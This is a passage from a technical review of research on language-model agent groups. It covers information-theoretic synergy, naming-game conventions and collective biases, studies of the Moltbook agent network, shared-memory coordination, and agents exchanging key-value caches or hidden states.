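| Practical criterion: p-value for corrected scores above zero | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Emergence capacity: groups with *p* < 0.05 | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| The same, using minimum mutual information | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| Emergence capacity, three categories, trends removed: p-value | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Emergence capacity, three categories, compared with simulated searchers: p-value | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

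In the last two rows, the same measure supports opposite conclusions depending on the correction. Riedl considers the comparison with simulated searchers stricter and takes it as evidence that only the theory-of-mind groups had synergy beyond what independent responses to feedback produce. Preferring that baseline is reasonable, but the evidence is then a single p-value of 0.025 among many tests. In a plain-language summary, Riedl describes both emergence measures as significantly elevated with the theory-of-mind prompt, which does not match the first three rows.

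Riedl describes minimum mutual information as a conservative choice because it tends to overestimate redundancy. For two agents, however, it is not conservative, because any extra redundancy adds the same amount of synergy. The lower percentages in the third row probably come from the different small-sample correction he used with this measure.

### Triplets, roles and success

To look beyond pairs, Riedl calculated how much the current guesses of three agents jointly reveal about the group's next error, a quantity he calls *I*₃. He then subtracted what the best pair among the three reveals:

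*G*₃ = *I*₃ − (information from the best pair)

A fifth of the groups had a significant *G*₃. With the theory-of-mind prompt, *I*₃ was higher than in both other conditions, but *G*₃ was lower than with the plain prompt (*p* = 0.036) and no different than with the persona prompt. The groups that Riedl considers best coordinated thus had more predictable errors, but the third agent contributed little to the prediction. In their summary of the experiment, Riedl and Rosas locate the synergy in "agent pairs, not triplets".

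Neither quantity isolates synergy. If three agents all copy one bit that determines the next error, *I*₃ is one bit, all of it redundant. *G*₃ also includes any information the third agent carries by itself, so if each agent holds an independent bit and the target consists of all three, *G*₃ is one bit without any interaction. Groups with a high *I*₃ can still fail. When Riedl repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, 15.8 per cent of groups had a significant *I*₃, compared with 2 per cent for GPT-4.1. The small model's guesses swung back and forth so regularly that they predicted the next error well, but about 90 per cent of its groups never found the target.

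The evidence for distinct roles is clearer. Riedl fitted three regression models to each group's guesses. The first allowed only for differences between rounds, the second also let each agent have its own average level, and the third let each agent change at its own rate. If the second or third fitted significantly better, he counted the agents as differentiated. Differentiation was more common with personas than without, and most common with the theory-of-mind prompt. It did not matter which personas a group had or how diverse they were.

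However, the experimenter gave the agents their personas. An agent playing a cautious character might guess low in every round even if it were alone, so stable differences between agents do not necessarily show that the group worked out a division of labour. The additional differentiation with the theory-of-mind prompt is more interesting because both conditions used personas. But an agent told to complement the others can follow that instruction by imagining what they will do, without being influenced by what they actually did.

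Despite these differences in coordination, success did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In a regression across groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did, with a coefficient of 0.24 (*p* = 0.014). Since e^0.24 is about 1.27, each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio associated with a unit of synergy by about 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need redundancy to pursue the same goal and synergy to contribute different things to it.

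Measuring this relationship is difficult because unsuccessful groups play longer and have more time to develop synergy. Riedl therefore used only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23 per cent of groups that had finished by then. But he did not assign synergy and redundancy at random, so another factor may explain their relationship with success. In a further analysis, he estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but this estimate fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

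Results from four other models were mixed. The last column combines the p-values of all groups on the practical criterion:

| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

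The theory-of-mind prompt had the highest success rate only with Llama-3.1-70B, where it led by two points. Gemini's groups succeeded most often overall, but their combined result on the practical criterion was not significant, though their corrected scores were clearly positive in two conditions. The combined test for emergence capacity was highly significant for all four models, including the small Llama model that nearly always failed. Since this measure detects emergence even in groups stuck in oscillation, it is probably responding to the regularity of their guesses.

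Qwen3 agents often reasoned in circles when the feedback contradicted their own binary search. One kept puzzling over how 8 could be too low and 9 too high when guesses had to be whole numbers, because it did not consider that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl had to add a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed they were re-evaluating it more than once.

### Shared feedback and random draws

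The feedback in this game is a common cause of the agents' guesses and also a way for them to influence one another. To separate these effects, a researcher could give ten agents the feedback recorded from another group with the same target. The agents would still react to a shared signal, but their guesses could no longer affect one another. Any synergy that remained would not come from interaction among them.

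Groups can also reach the target by luck. Suppose the target is 55, all ten agents have just guessed 5, and each independently moves to 6 with probability one half. The group succeeds in that round if exactly five agents move, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about 25 per cent. No agent needs a role or any idea of what the others will do. This would explain why a higher temperature helped in Riedl's preliminary runs.

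*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in the same game, in groups of 2 to 17 players. In some games the feedback also gave the size of the error. People used this information well, but most models gained little from it or did worse. On average, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of their error in the next round, while the models' groups corrected about 139 per cent, overshooting the target.

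People and language-model agents differed most clearly in how often they changed their guess. In large groups with numerical feedback, 19 per cent of people kept the same number for an entire game, which left fewer players to coordinate. No language-model agent did this. Agents on the same model sometimes made identical guesses, and mixing models made their behaviour more varied but did not improve their results. When Maini and colleagues trained a Qwen model to keep its guess more often, the groups that solved the most games were often those with an intermediate tendency to keep their guesses. The calculation for the target of 55 may explain this, since a group fails if every player changes their guess or if every player keeps it.

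These findings make it less likely that Riedl's agents often developed the stable division of labour seen in people, although the models and prompts were different. His data also consist of the agents' guesses, so they cannot show whether the agents' hidden states carried joint information.

### Synergy as the criterion of emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They point out that AI researchers use "synergy" for interactions between parts of a network, for the advantage of a team over one agent, and for people's gains from working with AI. Without a common definition, researchers cannot compare or properly dispute these claims. A definition based on synergistic information would allow data to refute them, and it would apply equally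 to parts of a network, groups of agents, and teams of people and machines.

They also argue that simpler measures do not distinguish between kinds of information with different practical consequences. Redundant information survives the loss of an agent, because others still have it. Synergistic information disappears if one necessary agent fails, but a group of a given size can represent far more of it. An operator who knows only that the agents' states are strongly related cannot tell whether the information they share is redundant or synergistic.

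Their best evidence that synergy matters comes from single models. They cite Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that the middle layers of several language models contained the most synergy between components, and that removing highly synergistic components damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. For groups of agents, they rely on an experiment by Riedl, who randomly assigned the prompts but did not test whether the group depended on any agent's contribution by removing or replacing it.

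Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which target to use, how far ahead to predict or how to measure redundancy. They recommend reporting at least two redundancy measures that can disagree. They answer critics who prefer simpler statistics by saying that those statistics remain useful and that decomposition clarifies what each one captures. This defence justifies the decomposition's concepts better than its numerical values, since the synergy in the AND example is 0.31 or 0.50 bits depending on the definition.

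A more serious objection is that agents who never interact can satisfy the criterion. Suppose one planner reads a report on whether the substation works, another reads whether a crew is available, and the plan succeeds only if both are true. If each is independently true half the time, this is the AND example again. The planners carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters to their task, but neither knows that the other exists. Under Riedl and Rosas's guidelines, researchers should also show that interaction produced the synergy, and rule out shared cues and each agent's dependence on its own past. These requirements are needed to distinguish a collective from a collection of individuals, because measuring synergy alone cannot do so.

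The criterion also excludes some effects of interaction. Ten planners might choose different orders of districts if they exchanged no messages. If they do exchange messages and nine adopt the order that the tenth proposed, each planner holds the whole order, so the information is entirely redundant. Riedl and Rosas would not call this emergence, and they list simple diffusion among the explanations that researchers have to rule out before claiming synergy.

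## Conventions and biases that form through interaction

Interaction can also give every member of a group the same complete piece of information. For example, motorists in most countries all know the whole convention of keeping to the right, though keeping to the left would work just as well if everyone did it. Researchers use the naming game to test whether language-model agents form such conventions. In this game, agents earn points for choosing the same name as a partner, and no name is better than any other.

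### A few rounds of the naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game mostly with populations of 24 agents, all on the same model. At each step, a program picks two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what its partner chose. An agent's prompt contains its last five meetings but describes a game against a single "Player 2" and never mentions a population. The program shuffles the list every time, so agents can't settle on a letter because of its position.

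When agents can choose between only two letters, Q and M, they mostly repeat their letter after a match and switch after a mismatch. In tests of Llama-3.1-70B, 99.4 per cent of agents's choices after a successful first meeting were repeats, and 97.3 per cent of those after a failed one were switches.

Suppose four agents follow this rule. In the first round, A says Q and B says M, so they fail, while C and D both say M. In the second round, A switches to M and matches C, while B switches to Q and fails with D, which repeats M. If B and D then both switch, B returns to M and D becomes the only agent ready to say Q. This could go on forever, because two agents that fail just exchange letters. The four can agree only if one of them breaks the rule. If D keeps M after its failure, all four will say M in the next round and, if they follow the rule from then on, in every later round.

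The exceptions to the rule favour M, although agents with an empty memory choose M and Q about equally often. When a match was followed by a failure, the Llama agents stayed with the matched letter 16 per cent of the time if it was M, but only 6 per cent if it was Q. After two failures in a row, agents that had just said Q switched to M in 85 per cent of cases, while agents that had just said M switched to Q in only 45 per cent.

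### A bias that single agents do not show

In the main experiment, with ten letters to choose from, the populations settled on a single letter with all four models tested. Further runs with Llama-3-70B reached agreement with 200 agents and with all 26 letters of the alphabet. Some letters won much more often than others. With the full alphabet the winner was always A, which single agents already preferred. With Q and M, single agents had no significant preference, but most populations did:

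| Model | First choices of M | Runs ending on M | Runs ending on Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48.7% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 50.8% | 40 | 0 |
| Llama-2-70b | 50.1% | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 14 |

Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence is very strong for the three Llama models but weak for Claude, whose runs split 26 to 14. Forty tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 8 per cent of the time. The bias also depends on the names. When Llama-3-70B populations chose between F and J, F won only 24 of 40 runs, which could easily happen by chance.

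The Claude runs provide the clearest sign that interaction produced the agreement. The agents in a run end up with the same letter, but the letter varies between runs, so one agent's final choice carries about 0.93 bits of information about another's. The Llama-3.1 agents always settle on M, so the same calculation gives zero. The final letters can't show whether the model already preferred M, but the first choices show that it didn't, because an agent that has met nobody picks Q about half the time.

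### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers then started populations in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always said the other. They looked for the smallest number of committed agents that could convert everyone else:

| Model | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
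| Llama-2-70b | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

The required share ranges from zero to a two-thirds majority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama-3-70B agents remembered three meetings instead of five and the researchers ran that test only three times.

For all three Llama models, the favoured letter was harder to overturn. Claude's thresholds were equal, which fits its weak bias. Populations of Llama-3.1 abandoned Q even without committed agents, apparently because individual agents departed from Q about ten times as often as from M. After two matches on Q, an agent said M about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent for saying Q after two matches on M.

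These takeovers are also good evidence of coupling. When the researchers changed what a few agents said but kept the model and instructions the same, the other agents' choices changed.

### Group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to much larger groups. Running thousands of language models would be too expensive, so the researchers replaced each agent with a lookup table. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers five meetings can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, the researchers recorded the model's probability of choosing each word, and the simulated agents drew their words from these probabilities. The results closely matched runs with live models.

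They tested eleven pairs of socially loaded words on four models and found three ways in which groups departed from their members' individual preferences. They call this collective misalignment, meaning a mismatch between the group and its members, not with human values.

- **Amplification:** Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of 24 chose it more often than single agents did.
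- **Creation:** agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups favoured "African".
- **Reversal:** agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups tended to settle on "gay". With Llama, this happened only in groups of six or more.

The word a group settles on can depend on the model. Given a choice between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running on GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents had nearly the same tendencies across all four models.

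The outcome became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 60 per cent of runs with 3 agents, 72 per cent with 10, 98 per cent with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the words. An operator who tested three agents and then deployed a thousand could easily miss such a bias.

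Small groups are less predictable because early luck matters more. If agents choose evenly at first, the share choosing a given word typically strays from one half by 16 percentage points in a group of 10, but by only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. For very large groups, Flint and colleagues ignore chance altogether and follow the share *x*ₖ of agents in each memory state *k*:

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

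*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The first term counts agents leaving state *k* and the second counts those arriving. For most pairs of words, either agreement on the weaker word is unstable, so that small deviations grow until the other word takes over, or agreement on each word is stable and the starting mix determines which one the group adopts. Large groups of the same model all start with empty memories and the same mix of first choices, so they settle on the same word.

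Some large Llama groups never agreed on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more". Each group used a single model, and any agent could meet any other. In a variant where agents also gave short reasons for their choices, groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet tested whether reversals also occur in this variant.

### Where the convention is stored

The model's weights do not change during the game, so the agreed letter can only be stored in the agents' records of recent meetings. Once the group agrees, each record contains the whole convention. If an operator removes one agent, the others keep using the same letter. If the operator wipes one agent's memory, that agent will guess a letter, and if the guess fails, it will almost certainly switch to the group's letter at its next meeting. Wiping every memory would destroy the convention, and a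 Claude population might then settle on the other letter.

The convention is therefore many copies of one piece of information, which the agents came to share by interacting. The agents don't represent it as a group's convention. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli asked several models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player.

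The lookup tables are enough to reproduce the collective bias, even though they contain only one agent's responses to its own memories. The bias looks like a better candidate for a group property because an agent's first choice does not reveal it, but testing a single agent in all 1,365 memory states would provide all the information needed to predict it. Making that prediction would take a simulation. The bias is surprising, and so weakly emergent, but it does not require a representation that the agents lack.

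### Did the models already know the game?

Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of experiments like these. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success was to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, correctly predicted how the game would converge. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents may be reproducing published findings instead of forming their own conventions.

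The critics also object that the original program pruned an agent's options to the matched name after each match, which would make repetition trivial. The reply is that pruning is a standard part of the naming game. The later work on group size gives a stronger answer, because agents in that model only add the latest meeting to memory and drop the oldest, and most groups still agree.

In discussing prior knowledge, Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that an agent that locked in its first successful name would hinder agreement across a population, since different pairs start with different names. They add that a memorised outcome could not explain why committed minorities succeed or why Llama-3.1 populations drop the name Q.

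The argument from minorities is weaker than it looks, because agents that learned their rule from the literature could also produce takeovers. If agents always repeated their choice after a match and switched after a failure, a single committed agent would eventually convert everyone, since each failed meeting would win it a convert and it would never switch. Training may well supply this rule, but the meetings determine which letter wins, as a Claude agent could not have learned from any literature whether its group would settle on Q or M. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger against using such populations to study how people form conventions, although they acknowledge that research affects people too. For example, economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

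### Agents trained together

Barrie and Törnberg doubt that researchers can rule out prior knowledge without strict control over the training data. Work on emergent language has such control, because it trains small networks from scratch. In a typical signalling game, a sender sees an object *x* and sends a message *m*, and a receiver tries to reconstruct *x* from *m*. Training adjusts both networks to increase the average of

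log *R*(*x* | *m*)

where *R*(*x* | *m*) is the probability that the receiver assigns to the correct object. This also raises a lower bound on the mutual information between objects and messages.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained two agents that each saw only their own private state but needed to know their partner's. The agents started without any language and had seven symbols and ten steps per episode. Their messages came to carry mainly information about the sender's own state. The agents also learned to detect when the symbol echoed back to them differed from the one they had meant to send.

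A code of this kind is stored in the weights, so it survives when an operator clears the agents' contexts. It can also be divided between the agents. When one network only sends and the other only receives, the first has the encoding rule and the second has the decoding rule. Suppose one pair of networks learns to use symbol 1 for "red" and symbol 2 for "blue", and a second pair learns the opposite. If the pairs exchange receivers, every message fails, even though no network has changed.

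In *How agents see things* (2018), Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni studied pairs of networks that had learned to communicate about photographs. The two networks' internal representations aligned almost perfectly with each other but did not capture what kinds of object the photographs showed. The networks could even communicate about random noise. A high similarity score between agents trained together therefore doesn't show that they have learned a common concept.

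### Language as a shared inference

In *Generative Emergent Communication*, Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) propose that a shared language can represent what its users collectively observe, as well as coordinate their choices. Their theory builds on predictive coding, the idea that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises its internal model when the predictions are wrong. Collective predictive coding extends this idea to a whole society. The shared words act as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that accounts for all the members' observations together. Members infer this variable by communicating, although none of them has access to everyone's observations.

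The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical procedure, illustrates how two agents might do this. Suppose two planners see different parts of the same damage and need one word for its cause, "flood" or "ice". Both causes are equally likely beforehand. The first planner's observation has a probability of 0.8 after a flood and 0.2 after an ice storm. For the second planner's observation, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. Someone with both observations would compare 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 with 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and conclude that the probability of a flood is two thirds.

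The planners can arrive at the same figure without pooling what they saw. The first proposes words according to its own belief, so it says "flood" 80 per cent of the time. The second accepts a new word with probability

min[1, P(its observation | new word) / P(its observation | current word)]

If the current word is "ice", the pair changes to "flood" with probability 0.8 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.4. If the current word is "flood", the pair changes to "ice" with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Over many rounds, the word is "flood" 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = two thirds of the time. Alone, the first planner would have put the probability of a flood at 80 per cent and the second at 33 per cent. The pair's usage reflects a probability that neither planner has calculated, so it is a much better candidate for a group representation than agreement on a letter.

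Whether language-model agents do anything like this is an open question. The naming-game experiments cannot settle it because their agents observe nothing that a name could describe. In a proper test, researchers would give agents different private observations of one object and calculate the word usage that the combined observations imply. The results would support the theory if agents accepted words at the predicted rates and if changing one agent's observation shifted the group's usage by the predicted amount. Agents that only copied the most common word would not meet both conditions.

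Taniguchi and colleagues also argue that human language encodes a collective model of the world, and that language models acquire knowledge of the world by learning an approximation of that collective model from text. This is harder to test, because a language model could also acquire this knowledge from individual authors who each described their part of the world correctly. One could train language models on text from two simulated societies whose members make the same observations, but allow communication in only one society. If the theory is right, the model trained on that society's text should learn more about the world.

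### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had far more participants than any of these experiments but almost none of their controls. Li, Li and Zhou (*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, 2026) analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments up to 8 February 2026. To test whether an agent's posts became more similar to a post it had commented on, they compared up to 20 of its posts from before the comment with the same number from after it. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on. The average change was about zero in both cases. Agents also did not move towards the style or subjects of their own most popular posts.

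The researchers then published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which were inconsistent. This suggests that the agents had no common points of reference, though an agent may ignore a question for many other reasons.

*MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that agents respond strongly to social rewards and converge on the norms of their communities. Some of the disagreement may come from *MoltNet*'s longer study period and its focus on separate communities. Agents could adopt a community's format without their posts becoming more like any particular post they commented on. The conflicting findings on rewards are harder to explain.

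De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, found that activity and popularity on Moltbook were distributed much as they are on human platforms, with a few very active accounts and a few very popular posts. This resemblance doesn't establish that the agents shared norms, because a ranking system that shows popular posts to more agents could produce such a pattern even if they shared none.

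It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. The platform's security was so poor that people could post as any agent. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas people can intervene at any time. For each author, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Among the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, he classified the 15.3 per cent who scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent who scored above 1 as influenced by humans.

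These figures probably understate autonomy, because an agent need not post every time it wakes. If it posts at random on a fraction *p* of the times it wakes, its score is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the time. Random skipping alone cannot push the score above 1, but a breakdown can. An agent that usually posts every four hours scores over 1.5 if one gap in 20 lasts two days.

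Ning Li had no posts of known origin to check the method against. He relied instead on a 44-hour shutdown, after which operators had to log their agents in again. But he contradicts himself about which agents returned first, naming those under human influence in one place and the regularly scheduled ones in another.

His evidence about particular trends is more persuasive. References to "my human", which appeared in 17.2 per cent of posts before the shutdown and looked like a convention among agents, could have come from a shared prompt. The platform's own instruction file suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. He also found that four accounts had written about a third of the comments in his sample, often within seconds of each other, which suggests that scripts ran the accounts. Two of the four wrote 18 per cent of the comments in the data that Li,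 Li and Zhou used. Scripts do not adapt to what they comment on, so they may have diluted any influence among the other agents.

*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) treats Moltbook as a hybrid of people and machines, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that no one can tell from public records how much of the activity was autonomous. The platform's operators could test for influence between agents more directly by hiding a random selection of posts from some agents, showing those posts to others, and comparing what the two groups write afterwards.

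## Agents that share a memory or exchange hidden states

Researchers who run a shared store can log every entry and every read, which outsiders cannot do on a public network. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* did this for groups of four agents that never learned of one another's existence. Two agents in each group each had half of one problem. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (C_B in its instructions) and multiply the result by another digit sum, C_A. Only its partner had the number needed for C_A, 659838. The sums are 34 and 39, so the correct answer for both agents was 1,326, which neither could compute from its own instructions. The other two agents had ordinary arithmetic problems.

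The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, for saving intermediate results. Agents could list, read and write entries, but a listing showed only the entries' names, not who wrote them. In this run, all four agents found the store empty and saved a result. The two partners then listed the store again, read each other's sums and submitted 1,326.

A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written description, without seeing the original program or results. Before comparing outcomes, the two exchanged hashes of their files, short codes that would reveal any later change. The table gives the number of runs in which an agent read an entry that another agent had written:

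| Model | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |

The agents in the lower rows seldom saved anything a partner could use. Agents almost always read another agent's entry once they had seen it listed, so reading was not the problem. When the experimenters put the missing sums into the store beforehand, Claude Sonnet 5 pairs solved the problem in 98 of 100 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash pairs in all 100.

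GPT-6 Astra's perfect score depended on one phrase in the instructions, "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, agents read each other's entries in only 1 of 50 runs in each version of the experiment. They checked the store once, found it empty and didn't check again. Many also stopped saving their own result.

The paper concludes that agents accessed and used each other's results, but does not claim that they meant to communicate. It notes that GPT-6 Astra saved its sum in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private. This is weak evidence about intention because the instructions were identical and an agent could not tell which kind of store it had, so an agent that hoped for a reader would have written to a private store just as often. The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 agents in the original that needed a partner's sum and read another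 agent's entry, only 21 mentioned anyone else, such as a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that expected a value "from another worker".

The agents also did not have to agree on names for their entries. Both partners' instructions used the labels C_A and C_B, and 396 of the 615 readings in the original were of entries whose labels the tasks supplied. The agents therefore knew where to look because of a common cause, the supplied labels, and got the number itself through coupling via the store.

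### The key-value cache

An agent that reads a shared text has to process it from the beginning. A latent channel can save this work by passing on what another agent has already computed. While a transformer generates text, it stores the attention keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache, because every later position will need them. These keys and values never change, since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. For each token, Qwen2.5-1.5B stores 256 numbers for the key and 256 for the value at each of its 28 layers, or 14,336 in total.

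*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) describes LatentMAS, a system whose agents pass each other these caches. In its basic form, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all running on the same model, work on a question in turn. The planner reads the question and its own instructions but writes no text. Instead, the system feeds the final-layer hidden state at the last position back in as the next input, typically 40 to 80 times. Zou and colleagues call the resulting states latent thoughts.

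A final-layer state looks different from the vectors that the model normally receives as input, so the system first converts it with a matrix:

*e* = *hW*ₐ, where *W*ₐ ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺*W*ᵢₙ

Here *h* is the hidden state and *e* is the new input. *W*ᵢₙ contains the model's input vectors for all tokens, *W*ₒᵤₜ contains the vectors it uses to score them, and ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, the closest substitute for an inverse when a matrix has no exact one. Both matrices are already part of the model, so this step needs no training.

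The system then copies the planner's cache in front of the critic's at each layer, so the critic attends to the planner's positions as if they came earlier in its own context. The critic adds its latent thoughts and passes on the longer cache, and so on until the solver writes the answer. Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver produces the same output from the cache as it would from the previous agent's outputs, because it has the same weights as the sender and would have computed the same keys and values itself.

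### What the gains are compared with

On average over nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was 14.6 per cent more accurate than a single model in the chain arrangement, and 13.3 per cent more accurate in an arrangement where several specialists report to a summariser. Against the same arrangements of agents exchanging text, the gains were 2.8 and 4.6 per cent. These are some of the results for a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, in per cent correct:

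| Benchmark | Single model | Agents using text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.1 | 92.3 | 93.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 91.0 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 53.0 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 64.8 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |

Agents that communicate in text achieve nearly all of the same improvement over a single model, except in programming and competition mathematics. On the AIME, a mathematics competition, LatentMAS leads by only one problem out of 30. Its advantages in speed and token use are larger and more consistent. On average, it ran about four times as fast as the text-based systems and generated 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens.

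*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reached less favourable conclusions. Removing the transfer between agents left accuracy in mathematics and science about the same or raised it. In programming, latent communication beat a single agent, but communicating in text did substantially better, which contradicts the MBPP+ result. The conversion matrix made no significant difference to accuracy on any of three benchmarks, whereas Zou and colleagues had credited it with gains of 2.3 to 5.3 per cent.

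### Links between different models

A receiver can use a copied cache directly only if it runs on nearly the same weights as the sender. For other pairs, engineers train a link. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) writes this as

*z* = *f*(*h*(*q*))

where *h*(*q*) stands for the sender's internal states for a question *q*, and *f* is the link that turns them into an input *z* for the receiver. The receiver then answers from *q* and *z* together. Training adjusts only *f*, and both models keep their weights. The method in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) passes final-layer hidden states through a small attention layer and a projection, and inserts the results between two marker tokens in the receiver's input. Another system, Cache-to-Cache (C2C), trains a projector that translates one model's cache into another's. *Beyond tokens*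 (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that hidden states convey less than a full cache because they lack the keys that a receiver needs to attend to earlier tokens.

Deng and colleagues gave a receiver model a sender's cache or hidden states, either adding them to the receiver's own or replacing the receiver's own with them. The receiver read a passage with the answer blanked out, and the sender, usually a copy of the same model, read the full passage. When the receiver could attend to the sender's cache as well as its own, its accuracy rose from 18 to 55.5 per cent without any training. Training small adapters raised it to 69.5 per cent, about the same as when the receiver read the full passage itself (66.5 per cent). With the same adapters but a cache from the blanked-out passage, it scored only 20 per cent.

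Accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced keys in the receiver's cache with the most similar of 6,000 keys that the same model had computed for other texts, although the substitutes were close to the originals (cosine similarity 0.83). They attribute this to the way the model divides attention among keys according to their relative scores. If two keys score 5 and 4, they receive 73 and 27 per cent of the attention. An error that changes the scores to 4.4 and 4.6 gives them 45 and 55 per cent, so most of the attention goes to the wrong position.

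This result rules out only approximate substitutes for the receiver's own keys. When the receiver got exactly the keys it would have computed from the full passage, it did as well as if it had read the passage. A copy of the same model can supply those exact keys, so exchanging caches can still work between copies.

Replacing the receiver's hidden states with the sender's worked better than adding the two together. The researchers overwrote the receiver's states only at the blanked-out words. The paper reports that this matched reading the full passage, at 74.2 per cent each, but the replacement figure covers only the 89 questions that the receiver could answer from the full passage, while the full-passage figure covers all 120. On all 120, the receiver scored 56.7 per cent with the sender's states and 20 per cent without help. The researchers had to specify which positions and which layer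 to overwrite.

Sharing between model families failed for both caches and hidden states. Even within a family, one trained adapter worked when the sender's cache had a cosine similarity of 0.9994 to the receiver's but did no better than the control at 0.9933. Separately trained models may therefore group the same items together and still be unable to use each other's caches.

### What the channels carry

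*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?*, also from ICML 2026, analysed the hidden states in a four-agent latent system that worked on mathematics, science and programming questions. Probes could identify the task and each agent's role almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because both are in the agent's prompt. The agents left most of the available space effectively unused. Zou and colleagues had calculated that latent thoughts in Qwen3-8B could in theory be 377 times as efficient as text, but the agents seem to use little of that capacity.

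Probes could also predict from the hidden states whether an answer was correct, most easily in the middle layers. But they did this equally well with a single agent, so the information did not come from collaboration. The four agents' states were highly redundant, despite their distinct roles.

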